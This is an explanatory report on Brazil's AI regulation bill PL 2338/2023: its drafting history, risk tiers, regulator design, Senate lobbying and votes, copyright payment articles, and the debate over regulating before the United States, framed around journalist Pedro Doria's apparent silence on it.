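# Pedro Doria on Brazil's AI regulation bill, PL 2338/2023

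## Pedro Doria and the bill

Pedro Doria is a Brazilian journalist who founded the news outlet Meio and covers politics and technology. PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL, in Portuguese) that would give Brazil its first general law on artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

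Before Meio, Doria led newsrooms at O Globo and O Estado de S. Paulo, two of the country's largest newspapers, according to Brazil Forum's speaker profile, *Pedro Doria*. The profile lists his current work as Meio and a weekly column for O Globo and for CBN, a news radio network. For more than two decades, he has followed how digital media have affected journalism. He also writes popular history, including *Fascismo à Brasileira*, on Brazil's integralist movement and the rise of its far right.

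Doria described Meio, which began as a morning email, in an interview with Joseph Lichterman for an online journalism course, *Module 4* (2021). The first issue went out in October 2016, on the Monday after the first round of the municipal elections. Each edition summarized the day's news in short items on politics, life, culture and "digital", with links to the original reports and quotations from newspaper columnists. The digital section covered technology in daily life more than gadgets. It might report a change to WhatsApp or an antitrust case against a big technology company. By 2021 Meio had 115,000 to 120,000 subscribers. About 7 or 8 percent of them paid (8,000 to 10,000 people), and advertisers paid to reach the rest. The company also made daily YouTube shows and a technology podcast that Doria co-hosted. He called himself "both a political and a tech journalist by trade."

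Searches for an O Globo column, a CBN commentary, a signed Meio essay or an episode of Doria's video series *Ponto de Partida* on PL 2338/2023 found nothing. This report therefore cannot say what he thinks of the bill's risk rules, the choice of regulator, payment for journalism or whether Brazil should legislate before the United States. The searches also found no text in which he connects the regulation of technology companies in general with AI. This is weak evidence that he has kept silent, and given his beat he may well have discussed the bill. Much of his work goes out on radio and video or to paying subscribers, where a keyword search can easily miss it.

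Meio's newsletter is weak evidence of Doria's own views on the bill. In the *Module 4* interview, he said that a second editor had taken over most of the parts he used to write, though he still usually wrote the Saturday edition. An unsigned item about the bill could therefore easily be a colleague's, and a quotation from a columnist gives that columnist's opinion. Doria did say that a publication needs a world view behind its choice of topics, but he was talking about editing, and the remark doesn't indicate what he would want from an AI law.

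Doria has a professional connection to the subject. He runs a news company and writes for others, and the bill would govern how AI companies use journalism. Brasil de Fato reported that it covers the copyright of journalists as well as artists.

### Where the bill came from

Brazilian legislators were drafting AI laws well before ChatGPT. Senator Styvenson Valentim presented two bills in 2019, one setting out principles for the use of AI and the other a national AI policy. Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo added another in 2021, and the Chamber passed its own bill, PL 21/2020, the same year. These were mostly short texts. Under a law made up of principles for companies to respect, a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system has very little basis for going to court.

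In 2022 Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists, made up of legal experts rather than senators, to write a *substitutivo*, a single new text to replace three of the earlier bills. The commission first met on 30 March, according to its minutes (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was the rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the draft. Hearings followed in April. According to the Senado Federal transcript of one of them, the commission had spent the previous day's three panels on what AI is and how to classify it, and was now turning to its effects.

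The commission finished in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Pacheco presented the draft as his own bill in early May 2023. The Brazilian Report wrote that month that experts considered the bill "born dated", because the commission had done its work before the boom in language models. That criticism is fair to the 2023 draft, since few people outside the field had used a chatbot like ChatGPT when the commission held its hearings. It applies less to the version the Senate eventually passed, because senators spent more than another year on the text and added rules for general-purpose and generative systems.

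Much of that work took place in a temporary Senate committee. According to the Senado Federal record of one of its meetings, the committee was set up with up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. It took until December 2024. The 2024 report by its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, lists Pacheco's bill, the older proposals, and a newer one by Senator Rodrigo Cunha on using AI to recreate the images and voices of dead people.

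After the Senate approved the bill, it still had to go to the Chamber of Deputies, because Brazil's constitution requires each house to review bills that start in the other. If the Chamber passes the Senate text unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If the Chamber rejects it, the bill fails. If the Chamber amends it, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or refuse the changes but cannot rewrite the bill. The Senate therefore has the last word in Congress on any point where the two houses differ, so it makes sense to take its version seriously even while deputies are rewriting it, as companies have been doing. The industry federation of Minas Gerais state (FIEMG) based its guide for businesses, *Estudo PL 2338/2023* (2025), on the text of 10 December 2024 and warned that it could still change.

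### Rules that depend on risk

The bill follows an approach called risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The rules depend mainly on how a technique is used, rather than on the technique itself. Face recognition, for example, can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd, and a mistake does far more harm in the second case. According to Brasil de Fato, the Senate text bases the level of risk on an assessment of how a tool affects human life and fundamental rights. The bill would ban uses of "excessive risk" and allow those of "high risk" under added duties, such as a written impact assessment of whom the system could harm and how its operator plans to prevent that harm. Most other uses would face lighter obligations.

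Pacheco's original bill required developers and companies to make the first assessment of their own systems' risk level, as The Brazilian Report explained. The regulator could then overrule them. No agency could inspect every product before its launch, and the company usually knows the product best. But the company also has a reason to classify its product as low-risk, so the scheme needs a regulator able to check the classification.

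General-purpose models make the classification harder. A hospital that buys a program to sort emergency patients knows what it is for, but the developer of a large language model does not know whether a customer will use it to draft wedding speeches or to screen job applicants, and those uses belong at different risk levels. A law can put separate duties on the developer or leave the burden with whoever puts the model to a risky use. Separate duties reach the company that understands the model, but they regulate it for uses that may never happen. Leaving the burden with the user can give a small business duties it lacks the information to meet.

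The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law, is the main model for the bill's risk categories, and the resemblance has been contentious. Mendes has responded publicly with Bruno Bioni, who also sat on the commission, and the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) reject imitation of either place. Mendes and Bioni are defending a draft they helped to write. Isabela Kalil, a researcher who has gone through the drafts, amendments and technical notes, is more detached. Her *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica* treats "risk" as one of the terms that the parties are fighting over, along with rights, governance and public participation. That seems right, because whether credit scoring, for example, counts as high-risk depends partly on evidence about errors and partly on how much error people will accept,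 and banks and borrowers will not agree.

### Who would enforce it

Brazil already has regulators for particular industries, such as the central bank, which supervises lenders, and the health agency Anvisa, which approves medical devices. The bill would leave them in charge of AI in their own fields and join them in a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, or SIA. The ANPD, the data protection authority that already enforces Brazil's privacy law, would coordinate the system and set general standards. It would also regulate AI directly where no sector regulator exists, a role lawyers call "residual".

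The two roles can conflict. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025), a legal opinion on the system, examines whether a residual regulator can also set parameters that sector regulators must follow. Suppose the central bank writes rules for AI in lending and the ANPD considers them too weak. If the ANPD's power is only residual, it has to stay out because lending already has a regulator, but if it can set binding parameters for everyone, it can insist on changes. The first reading keeps decisions with the agency that knows banking, while the second gives borrowers and patients the same standard of protection. A company that answers to several regulators would want to know which reading applies before it builds an AI system.

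The bill is also open to challenge in court. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies, but a senator proposed this bill, which sets up a regulatory system and gives a federal agency a new role. By December 2025 the government had its own companion bill. In *Indicação nº 121/2025*, Marques Junior (2025) submitted its text to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers for a legal opinion. The companion bill's first article creates the SIA to coordinate AI strategy and the powers to regulate, inspect and punish. It also adds "Development" to the system's name, before "Regulation".

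Brazil has no general AI law yet, but companies that use AI still face legal limits. Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act* warns businesses not to assume otherwise, since existing law already covers personal data, automated decisions and consumer products. A person denied credit by an algorithm can already ask for a review under the privacy law. The bill would add duties that apply before the system has turned anyone down.

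## The risk rules, the lobbying and the Senate vote, 2023 to 2024

No reaction by Doria to the Senate's vote on the bill turned up either. Senators, business groups, the bill's drafters and digital rights organizations argued publicly about the bill, mostly over which uses of AI the law should treat as dangerous.

### How the Senate text classifies a system

The Senate text exempts private, non-commercial use and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 13 lists banned uses, and Article 14 lists high-risk ones. Uses on neither list carry much lighter duties. The text defines only two levels of risk, excessive and high, though Tersandro Vilela, writing for BSB Capital, also counted medium and low.

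The bans cover AI that manipulates people into causing harm, autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens for access to services, and tools that use someone's personality or past to predict whether they will commit a crime. They also cover systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. The high-risk list includes AI used in hiring and firing, school admissions, medical diagnosis, the courts, self-driving vehicles, and decisions on who qualifies for essential public services.

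Regulators could add to the high-risk list. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, defended this in the committee's last meeting, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He argued that a closed list would soon be out of date and that a company with a dangerous but unlisted product would have an unfair advantage over competitors whose products were listed. He accepted that this gave regulators a lot of discretion, and added a duty to justify each addition. The duty helps a company challenge a decision, but a company launching a product still can't be sure it will stay off the list.

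Those responsible for a high-risk system must document it, test it, take steps against discriminatory bias and assess its likely effects on people. The people affected have the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and ask for a human to review it. Some principles, including human oversight and the ability to audit a system, apply at every level of risk, and Gomes rejected an amendment that would have limited them to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose and generative models with "systemic risk" must also write technical documentation and clear instructions, so that companies building on a model understand how it works.

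Pacheco's original bill required a self-assessment of risk, which is only a "good practice" in the Senate text. I think this weakens the bill more than the change of wording suggests. A company that skips the assessment still has to meet the high-risk duties if its system turns out to be high-risk, but the regulator may learn of the system only after someone complains or gets hurt.

Penalties run from a warning to suspension of the system. Fines are capped at R$50 million per violation (about US$8 million in December 2024) or, for companies, 2 percent of the group's revenue in Brazil, whichever is lower. A group with R$25 billion in Brazilian revenue therefore risks at most 0.2 percent of it per violation, while a group with R$2.5 billion or less risks up to 2 percent. For the largest companies, the threat of suspension probably matters more than the fine.

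### Face recognition on a phone and in the street

Brasil de Fato explained the risk levels using the example of face recognition, which is low risk when it unlocks a phone and high risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public places. The phone compares a face with the one its owner stored. If it makes a mistake, the owner has to type a code or, less often, a stranger gets in. The high-risk list excludes biometric checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the phone maker would face light duties.

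A face recognition camera on the street compares every passer-by with a list of wanted people. If it wrongly matched one person in a thousand, it would raise 100 false alarms a day at a station that 100,000 people cross daily, and each could end with police stopping an innocent person. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) cites a study of 151 people whom Brazilian police detained in 2019 after face recognition matches, which found that 90 percent were Black. Black and mixed-race Brazilians, whom such statistics usually count together, make up about 56 percent of the population. The 90 percent figure shows that Black Brazilians are the most affected when the system fails, but not how many of the matches were wrong, since it also depends on where police put cameras and whose names are on the list.

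On paper, the Senate text is stricter than Brasil de Fato's example suggests, because it bans real-time biometric identification in public spaces. But the exceptions are wide. Police could still use the cameras in a criminal investigation with a judge's permission, to look for missing people, to catch someone in the act of a more serious crime, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. Finding people with outstanding warrants is a large part of why police want such cameras, and the cameras have to scan everyone to find them. The ban would stop some uses, but a city could probably keep its camera network by tying it to a list of warrants.

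### What Brazil took from the EU AI Act

Like the bill, the EU AI Act bans a few practices and applies most of its duties to a longer list of high-risk uses. Its lists overlap heavily with the bill's. Both ban harmful manipulation and real-time face recognition in public, with exceptions for the police.

The Senate text is stricter than the EU law on some points and looser on others. It bans autonomous weapons, while the EU law doesn't cover military uses. The EU bans social scoring by companies as well as by governments, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, which the Senate text treats as high-risk. A European company that decides its product is exempt from the high-risk list must document why, while a Brazilian one would only be encouraged to check. European fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Brazil's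 regulators could add new fields to the high-risk list, while the European Commission can add uses only within fields the law already names. The bill also has a full chapter on the rights of affected people, which the EU law, having grown out of product safety rules, covers much less.

Senators who wanted a lighter law contributed some of what the bill took from European law. During the floor debate, recorded in Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), Senator Esperidião Amin asked Gomes to list uses that would not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. Four of Amin's five conditions closely follow exemptions in the EU AI Act. The fifth, which depends on the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, has no counterpart in the Act, and a company could claim it much more easily. Gomes accepted the suggestions and said his staff would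 work them into the text.

### How the text changed in 2024

Gomes presented his report to the committee on 18 June 2024, and senators took time to study it. A hearing on 1 July dealt with how to define excessive and high risk, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). Two days later the chair, Senator Carlos Viana, said that the bar association, federal prosecutors and everyone else involved supported the report, according to a Senado Federal transcript. That was far too optimistic. Gomes read a revised version on 4 July and presented the next one almost five months later, on 28 November.

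According to Brasil de Fato, an attempt to hold a committee vote failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), and because of resistance from the right. Shortly before the committee was due to resume on 3 December, the paper again named CNI as an opponent, along with Google and Meta. It also reported criticism that the new version had reduced duties to good practices, so that change was made by 28 November.

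The largest change came between the version of 28 November and the committee's vote on 5 December. Gomes removed the high-risk classification for AI that internet applications use to select and spread content, including the algorithms that decide what people see on social media. He accepted amendments from Senators Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas and part of one from Senator Marcos Rogério. He said the deleted wording was too generic and could harm freedom of expression. He also removed threats to the democratic process, political pluralism and the integrity of information from the criteria that regulators could use to classify more systems as high-risk.

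Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reported intense lobbying by large technology companies against the high-risk label for internet applications, and the label was removed. But the committee's minutes attribute the amendments to senators and record no request from Google or Meta. Marcos Rogério told the committee that he had worked hard to remove the information-integrity passages, because they would let a government body decide what is true. He may have held that view without prompting from any company. The lobbying probably helped, given the timing and how much the platforms stood to gain, but these sources don't show that it was decisive.

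A CNI lawyer spoke at a public hearing on self-regulation, according to a Senado Federal record. On 5 December Gomes thanked CNI among the organizations that had supported the bill and said it had "indicated convergence" with the text. He also thanked Febraban, the banks' federation, and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation. CNI apparently moved from opposition to convergence as the bill's duties were getting lighter. But business did not get seats for employers' confederations in the SIA or a free-trade zone for AI data centers, both of which Gomes rejected.

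Removing social media from the high-risk list also brought the bill closer to the EU law, its model. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommendation systems of the largest platforms on the EU's high-risk list, but the final law left them off.

### Too detailed, too European, too costly?

Critics objected to the bill's length and timing. One amendment on the Senate floor would have replaced its more than 75 articles with 16. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former science minister and the committee's vice-chair, told Congresso em Foco that the Senate should not hurry. He argued that Brazil should watch what other countries do and learn from the results, and that a longer debate would make the law less likely to become obsolete soon after it passed. He also opposed labeling entire sectors, such as health, as high-risk. This objection has some merit, since "health AI" includes both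 software that books appointments and software that reads scans. The Senate text partly addresses it by naming diagnosis and medical procedures rather than the whole sector.

The charge that the bill copies Europe dates from its first months. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an opinion article, criticized both the borrowed model and the jurists' decision to start over when Congress already had AI bills pending.

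The argument that a strict law may protect the large firms it is meant to restrain rests on fixed costs. An impact assessment takes lawyers and engineers, and the work does not shrink in proportion to the company. A bank can spread the cost over millions of customers, but a ten-person startup selling a hiring tool cannot. I find this the most serious of the three objections, though it applies only to high-risk uses. Gomes answered that most of the obligations now fall on those uses. The text also provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Neither answer helps a startup whose only product is high-risk.

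The drafters' reply is partly about the industry's motives. Bioni and colleagues recall that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives went to the US Congress in 2023 to ask for extensive regulation, even an agency to license AI models. Two years later the industry's message to Congress was very different, which they attribute partly to its realignment with the Trump administration. This change is a good reason not to treat the companies' current position as a neutral forecast of what regulation would do, but it doesn't help estimate what an impact assessment would cost a small Brazilian firm.

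Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, focused on the people whom AI systems judge. Its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) argues that AI reproduces discrimination already present in society, so developers have to work on transparency and diversity from the design stage. By this reasoning, waiting to regulate also does harm, because the systems are already in use. The coalition backed the bill although it wanted a stronger one. Paula Guedes, a member of its AI working group, told Brasil de Fato that the Senate text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should take up further changes.

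Both sides accepted that the text would become outdated. Izalci Lucas remarked that it needed a clause allowing changes every week. Gomes added a clause under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needs updating.

### The two votes

The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 by symbolic vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. According to Brasil de Fato, a deal between government and opposition made this possible. Both sides still expected a fight on the Senate floor. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, for the government, wanted to reopen the amendments on internet applications and freedom of expression, and Marcos Rogério wanted to move the copyright rules into a separate law.

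The full Senate approved urgent treatment the same day, but senators asked for more time to read the text, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported. When the bill came up on 10 December, Senator Eduardo Girão asked for another public debate first, with mostly business associations as speakers. Pacheco, who was presiding, refused, pointing to 12 hearings by the jurists, 14 by the committee and a debate on the Senate floor in June.

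The parties avoided the expected fight by agreeing to withdraw every request for a separate vote on part of the text, which Gomes confirmed when Senator Carlos Portinho asked. The government side thus gave up a vote on restoring social media to the high-risk list, and the opposition gave up one on copyright. Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining floor amendments, including one to restore the social media item and another to guarantee human review when an algorithm disciplines or fires a worker. To answer doubts about whether a senator's bill could create the SIA, he changed the text to only authorize the government to create it.

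The full Senate then passed the bill, also by symbolic vote, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*. The vote therefore produced no tally, but three senators declared their opposition: Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Cleitinho.

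## Copyright and whether to regulate before the United States, 2025 to 2026

The Chamber of Deputies gave the bill to a special committee in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Later that month Prado (2025), in *Regulação da IA*, warned deputies not to repeat the mistakes of the "fake news" bill, and listed merging separate regulatory debates among the main risks. The "fake news" bill would have regulated social media and made platforms pay for journalism. The Chamber's leadership withdrew it from a floor vote in 2023 when it lacked the support to pass.

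The committee spent much of 2025 on hearings. In August Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, proposed giving sector regulators priority in their own fields. In *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas*, Steibel (2025) also asked deputies to exempt new startups, systems that recently came out of university research, and low-risk AI. The exemption would go in Article 1, which sets the scope of the whole law, so it could free a startup from the copyright rules as well as the risk rules. A later hearing dealt with generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information. The Câmara dos Deputados transcript lists eight requests for it, from deputies as far apart politically as Adriana Ventura of the free-market Novo party and Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil.

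In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda, together with the government's companion bill on the SIA. But on 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to reach an understanding with the Senate, which has the last word, before holding a vote.

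By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). No later news of a report or a vote has turned up, so the bill is most likely still pending in the Chamber in early December 2026. A new Chamber takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate carry over to the next legislature but special committees lapse, so deputies may have to set up a new committee or take the bill straight to the floor.

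### Articles 62 to 66

Five articles of the Senate text cover copyright. Existing law gives AI companies little legal protection. The 1998 copyright law requires the owner's prior permission to copy a work or store it in a computer, and its list of exceptions does not mention text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work.

Article 62 requires a developer that uses protected works to publish a summary of them on an easily accessible website, within the limits of trade secrecy. The summary's usefulness would depend on details left to later regulation. A list of web addresses would let a newspaper check whether a company had used its articles, but a line such as "Portuguese-language news sites" would not. The European Commission's template for the equivalent EU duty falls between these, requiring most developers to name the largest 10 percent of the internet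 domains they collected from. Under a rule like that, a national newspaper would probably appear on the list and a small-town news site would not.

Article 63 creates an exception for text and data mining that lets research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries use protected works to research and develop AI systems without permission or payment. They must have lawful access to the works and no commercial purpose, and they may use only as much as the task requires, without harming the owner's normal market. They must store the copies securely and only for as long as needed. Institutions linked to or controlled by a company that sells AI systems do not qualify, which stops the company from having them do the copying and then taking the finished model.

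Article 64 lets owners prohibit the use of their works in developing AI wherever the exception does not apply. An owner who objects after training can still claim damages for what the company has already done. But the article leaves unclear whether companies need permission before training. A company could argue that "may prohibit" leaves it free to train until someone objects. Owners could answer that the 1998 law already requires permission in advance, and that Article 64 only confirms it. EU copyright law is clearer because it allows commercial mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right. Deputies could remove the doubt in a sentence, and they probably should, since treating silence as consent would favor companies over owners who have never heard of the law.

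Article 65 requires AI companies to pay for protected works they use in mining, training or developing their systems. Owners may negotiate directly or collectively, and may also allow free use of their works. The price must be reasonable and proportionate, given the size of the company and how far the system's output competes with the original works. Payment is due only to owners who live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. American publishers would therefore get nothing under this article unless the United States adopted a comparable right.

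Article 66 protects the people who appear in the material rather than its authors. AI systems that use images, voices or video of identifiable people must respect those people's personality rights under the Civil Code. A singer whose record label owns her recordings could use this article against an imitation of her voice even if the label had licensed the recordings.

### From a news site to a payment

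Suppose a reporter in Recife publishes a signed investigation into hospital contracts in a newspaper, and an AI company copies it with a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically. If a public university had copied it for noncommercial research, Article 63 would normally have allowed this without payment to the newspaper. The exception does not cover the company because its purpose is commercial.

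The newspaper might already have prohibited crawling in its terms of use or in a file that crawlers can read. If the company copied the article anyway, the newspaper could claim damages. If the newspaper had not objected, the company would still have to pay for using the article, and they might argue over whether the company also needed permission.

During training, the company's software splits the article into small pieces and repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next piece. The finished model does not normally contain the article as a file that someone could find. The newspaper therefore relies on the published summary to learn that the company used its work, or on the company's internal records if the dispute reaches court.

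Under Article 65, an investigation should be priced higher than an old weather report if a chatbot can summarize the investigation for people who would otherwise have visited the site. But few companies will negotiate article by article. If a company agreed to pay R$50 million a year for 100 million Brazilian articles, the average would be 50 centavos per article. A newspaper with a million articles in its archive would receive R$500,000, which could pay several reporters, while a freelancer with 200 articles would receive R$100.

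The payment might not go to the newspaper. Under the 1998 law, the economic rights in unsigned press articles belong to the publisher unless the parties agree otherwise, while the author of a signed article recovers the rights soon after publication. Many employment contracts transfer these rights to the newspaper, but if the Recife reporter's contract does not, the AI company could owe the money to her. Payments for journalism under the bill could therefore go to publishers or journalists, depending on contracts written without AI training in mind.

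### Whether AI companies should pay

Doria is both a journalist and a publisher, so he could be on either side of that contract. No statement by him from any year has turned up on whether AI companies should pay authors or publishers. He wrote about the rules for AI in general in July 2024, when the bill was still in the Senate committee. *A corrida da inteligência artificial* (Doria, 2024) lists data as one of the three resources needed to build a model, along with computing power and money. He argues that China's control of information makes good data harder to get there, because developers have to go through layers of official permission. This is weak evidence that he opposes copyright licences, because he was writing about censorship by a one-party state and didn't discuss who owns the data.

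Two of Doria's colleagues wrote more directly about copyright in the same Meio publication. Nelson Porto, its AI editor, argued that an image model learns patterns from pictures without copying them, much as people learn by observation. Heinar Maracy, who worked in marketing at Meio, described the record companies' lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio. Neither article gives Doria's opinion.

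Rights holders argue that AI companies pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and should pay for writing too. Newspapers also face competition, since a chatbot that answers a question using their reporting can take away a reader who would have seen an advertisement or bought a subscription. *Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Conteúdos Jornalísticos* (2026), a guide for members of the national newspaper association (ANJ), treats the unauthorized use of journalism by AI models as a threat that publishers are fighting in several countries. In August 2025 Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's largest newspapers, sued OpenAI over the use of its articles. If Congress does nothing, judges will have to settle such cases under the 1998 law.

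The competition argument is the stronger of the two. People also learn from newspapers without paying for each idea, but no human reader can answer millions of other readers' questions the same afternoon. The argument supports payment for products that replace the original more strongly than payment for every use in training, because a model that learns Portuguese grammar from old sports reports costs the newspaper almost nothing.

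Private deals show that payment is possible. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with the newspaper's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. But News Corp has famous titles, a huge English-language archive and the money to sue. A regional Brazilian newspaper has far less to bargain with, so the option of collective negotiation in Article 65 matters. Film and television producers already have organizations for this. EGEDA Brasil, which collects money for the owners of audiovisual works when others show or retransmit them, sent the special committee a submission on AI and copyright. ANJ is a trade association rather than a collecting society, so newspapers would need to set up much of the system for negotiating and collecting payments.

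Two think tanks, Reglab and the free-market Instituto Millenium, have argued against the payment rule. The economic case against it is serious. Finding and paying millions of owners costs money before any of them receives anything. If Brazilian texts become expensive and others stay free, developers may use fewer Brazilian texts, and their models may then give Brazilian users worse answers about Brazilian law, history and slang.

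Reglab supports its case with an estimate of R$21 billion, but the estimate's method and funders remain unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence. Its meaning also depends on what it counts. If it counts payments from AI companies to Brazilian copyright owners, most of the money could come from foreign firms, and Brazil as a whole might gain. If it counts investment or output that Brazil would never get, that would be a real loss, but estimating it requires guessing how companies would respond to a law that does not exist yet.

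A more immediate problem is that copyright law is mostly territorial, and the largest developers train their models outside Brazil. They could argue that Article 65 does not cover copies made on a server in Virginia, an argument unavailable to a São Paulo startup that trains its models in Brazil. Unless deputies apply the payment requirement to anyone selling a system in Brazil, it might bind local companies but miss the large developers whose payments would be big enough to matter.

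Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, has proposed allowing AI companies to train on copyrighted work and paying authors from AI revenue. This could avoid much of the problem of location, because a company earns revenue from Brazilian customers wherever it trained its model. A startup with no sales would owe nothing. If AI companies earned R$5 billion a year in Brazil, a 1 percent charge would raise R$50 million, and nobody would need to trace each article through a model.

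Owners would lose the right to refuse use of their works, and someone would have to divide the money. Dividing it by word count would reward whoever publishes the most text, including text written by AI, while dividing it by audience would send most of it to the large media groups. A charge on revenue would also fall on AI products that barely depend on protected works, such as software that inspects machine parts, unless the law excluded them. For ordinary web text, Maranhão's approach still looks more workable than millions of licences. It is less convincing for a novelist or an investigative newspaper with a good reason to refuse. Congress could keep the right to refuse for such works and pay for the rest from a common fund.

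### Whether to act before the United States

In his July 2024 essay, Doria suspected that big technology companies were lobbying for AI regulation partly to get a protected market, with limits strict enough to keep open models from existing. Anyone can download and run an open model; his example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. He credited open models with more transparency, lower cost and some protection against monopoly. He also said that opening access to tools with no filters carried a risk that was "not trivial", given how much discrimination and disinformation there already was. The essay has no argument on whether Brazil should legislate before the United States.

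Doria ended that part of the essay by saying that the debate could not be confined to the companies and had to include legislators and, above all, the public. That position is compatible with either passing a law soon or waiting. He also expected AI to spread in about 10 years, half the time the internet took, but he did not use this forecast to set a deadline for Congress.

His suspicion is a useful test for the copyright articles, whatever his own view of them. A company with billions in revenue can sign licences and employ people to keep records, but a volunteer group that releases an open model for free can do neither. The research exception may not cover the group if it isn't a research institution. Article 65 takes a company's size into account when setting the price, but a smaller developer would still have to find the owners. A strict payment rule could leave the largest companies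 with fewer competitors, even though they would pay the most.

The politics have changed since Doria wrote, with the industry reversing its position in Washington, as Bioni and colleagues described. In 2026, a Brazilian legislator is more likely to hear the industry warn that rules will drive away investment than ask for licences.

The United States still has no general federal law on AI. In July 2025 its Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and states have continued to legislate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Most of the Brazilian bill concerns people whom a hiring program rejects or a camera misidentifies, and these state laws do little for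 them. If Brazil waits for the United States to regulate first, it could therefore be waiting for a law that never comes or that deals with other problems.

American courts have moved faster than Congress on copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, a flexible exception in US law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Brazil has no equally broad exception, so its judges could reach a different result on the same facts, and even a US Supreme Court ruling would not settle what Brazil's 1998 copyright law allows.

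The EU's own delay is a better argument for waiting. It has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies and regulators needed were not ready in time. Brazil's high-risk rules follow the European ones closely, so deputies would be approving duties that nobody has yet seen work at scale. If they waited until 2029, they could find out what an impact assessment costs a small company and whether it catches any problems.

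Brazil also has less room for mistakes than the EU. Its market is smaller, and a company that finds the rules too expensive can release a product there late or not at all. The United States may retaliate. In July 2025 the US trade representative opened an investigation into Brazilian trade practices, including those affecting digital services. A law that made American companies pay Brazilian publishers but not American publishers would be an obvious target.

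This is a strong case for delaying the most expensive duties, but a much weaker one for delaying the whole law. The EU postponed its high-risk rules after its bans on the worst practices had taken effect. Under the Senate text, most rules would start two years after publication. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the high-risk duties would begin in 2029, after both new European dates. Deputies could use that time to see how the rules work in Europe, and could add a formal review before the duties start.

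Brazil would still have rules on AI if Congress waited to pass the bill. Startupi contrasted the postponed vote with the strict demands that the Superior Electoral Court was already making of companies for the 2026 campaign. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination, which overlap with the larger bill. A company could therefore face several sets of rules written by different bodies, and have less freedom to experiment than supporters of waiting want.

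Bioni and colleagues argue that Brazil should copy neither Europe nor Texas, but their argument is mostly about what the law should say. Texas passed a much lighter law in June 2025, which mainly forbids building AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination. A victim of a biased hiring program in Brazil would struggle under such a rule, because the bias usually comes from careless design or skewed data, and intent is very hard to prove. Brazil can reject the Texas model and still take longer than Europe to impose the costliest duties. Brazil would be most isolated in adopting the payment rule, which is also the part of the Senate's version that deputies have the best reason to rewrite before they vote.
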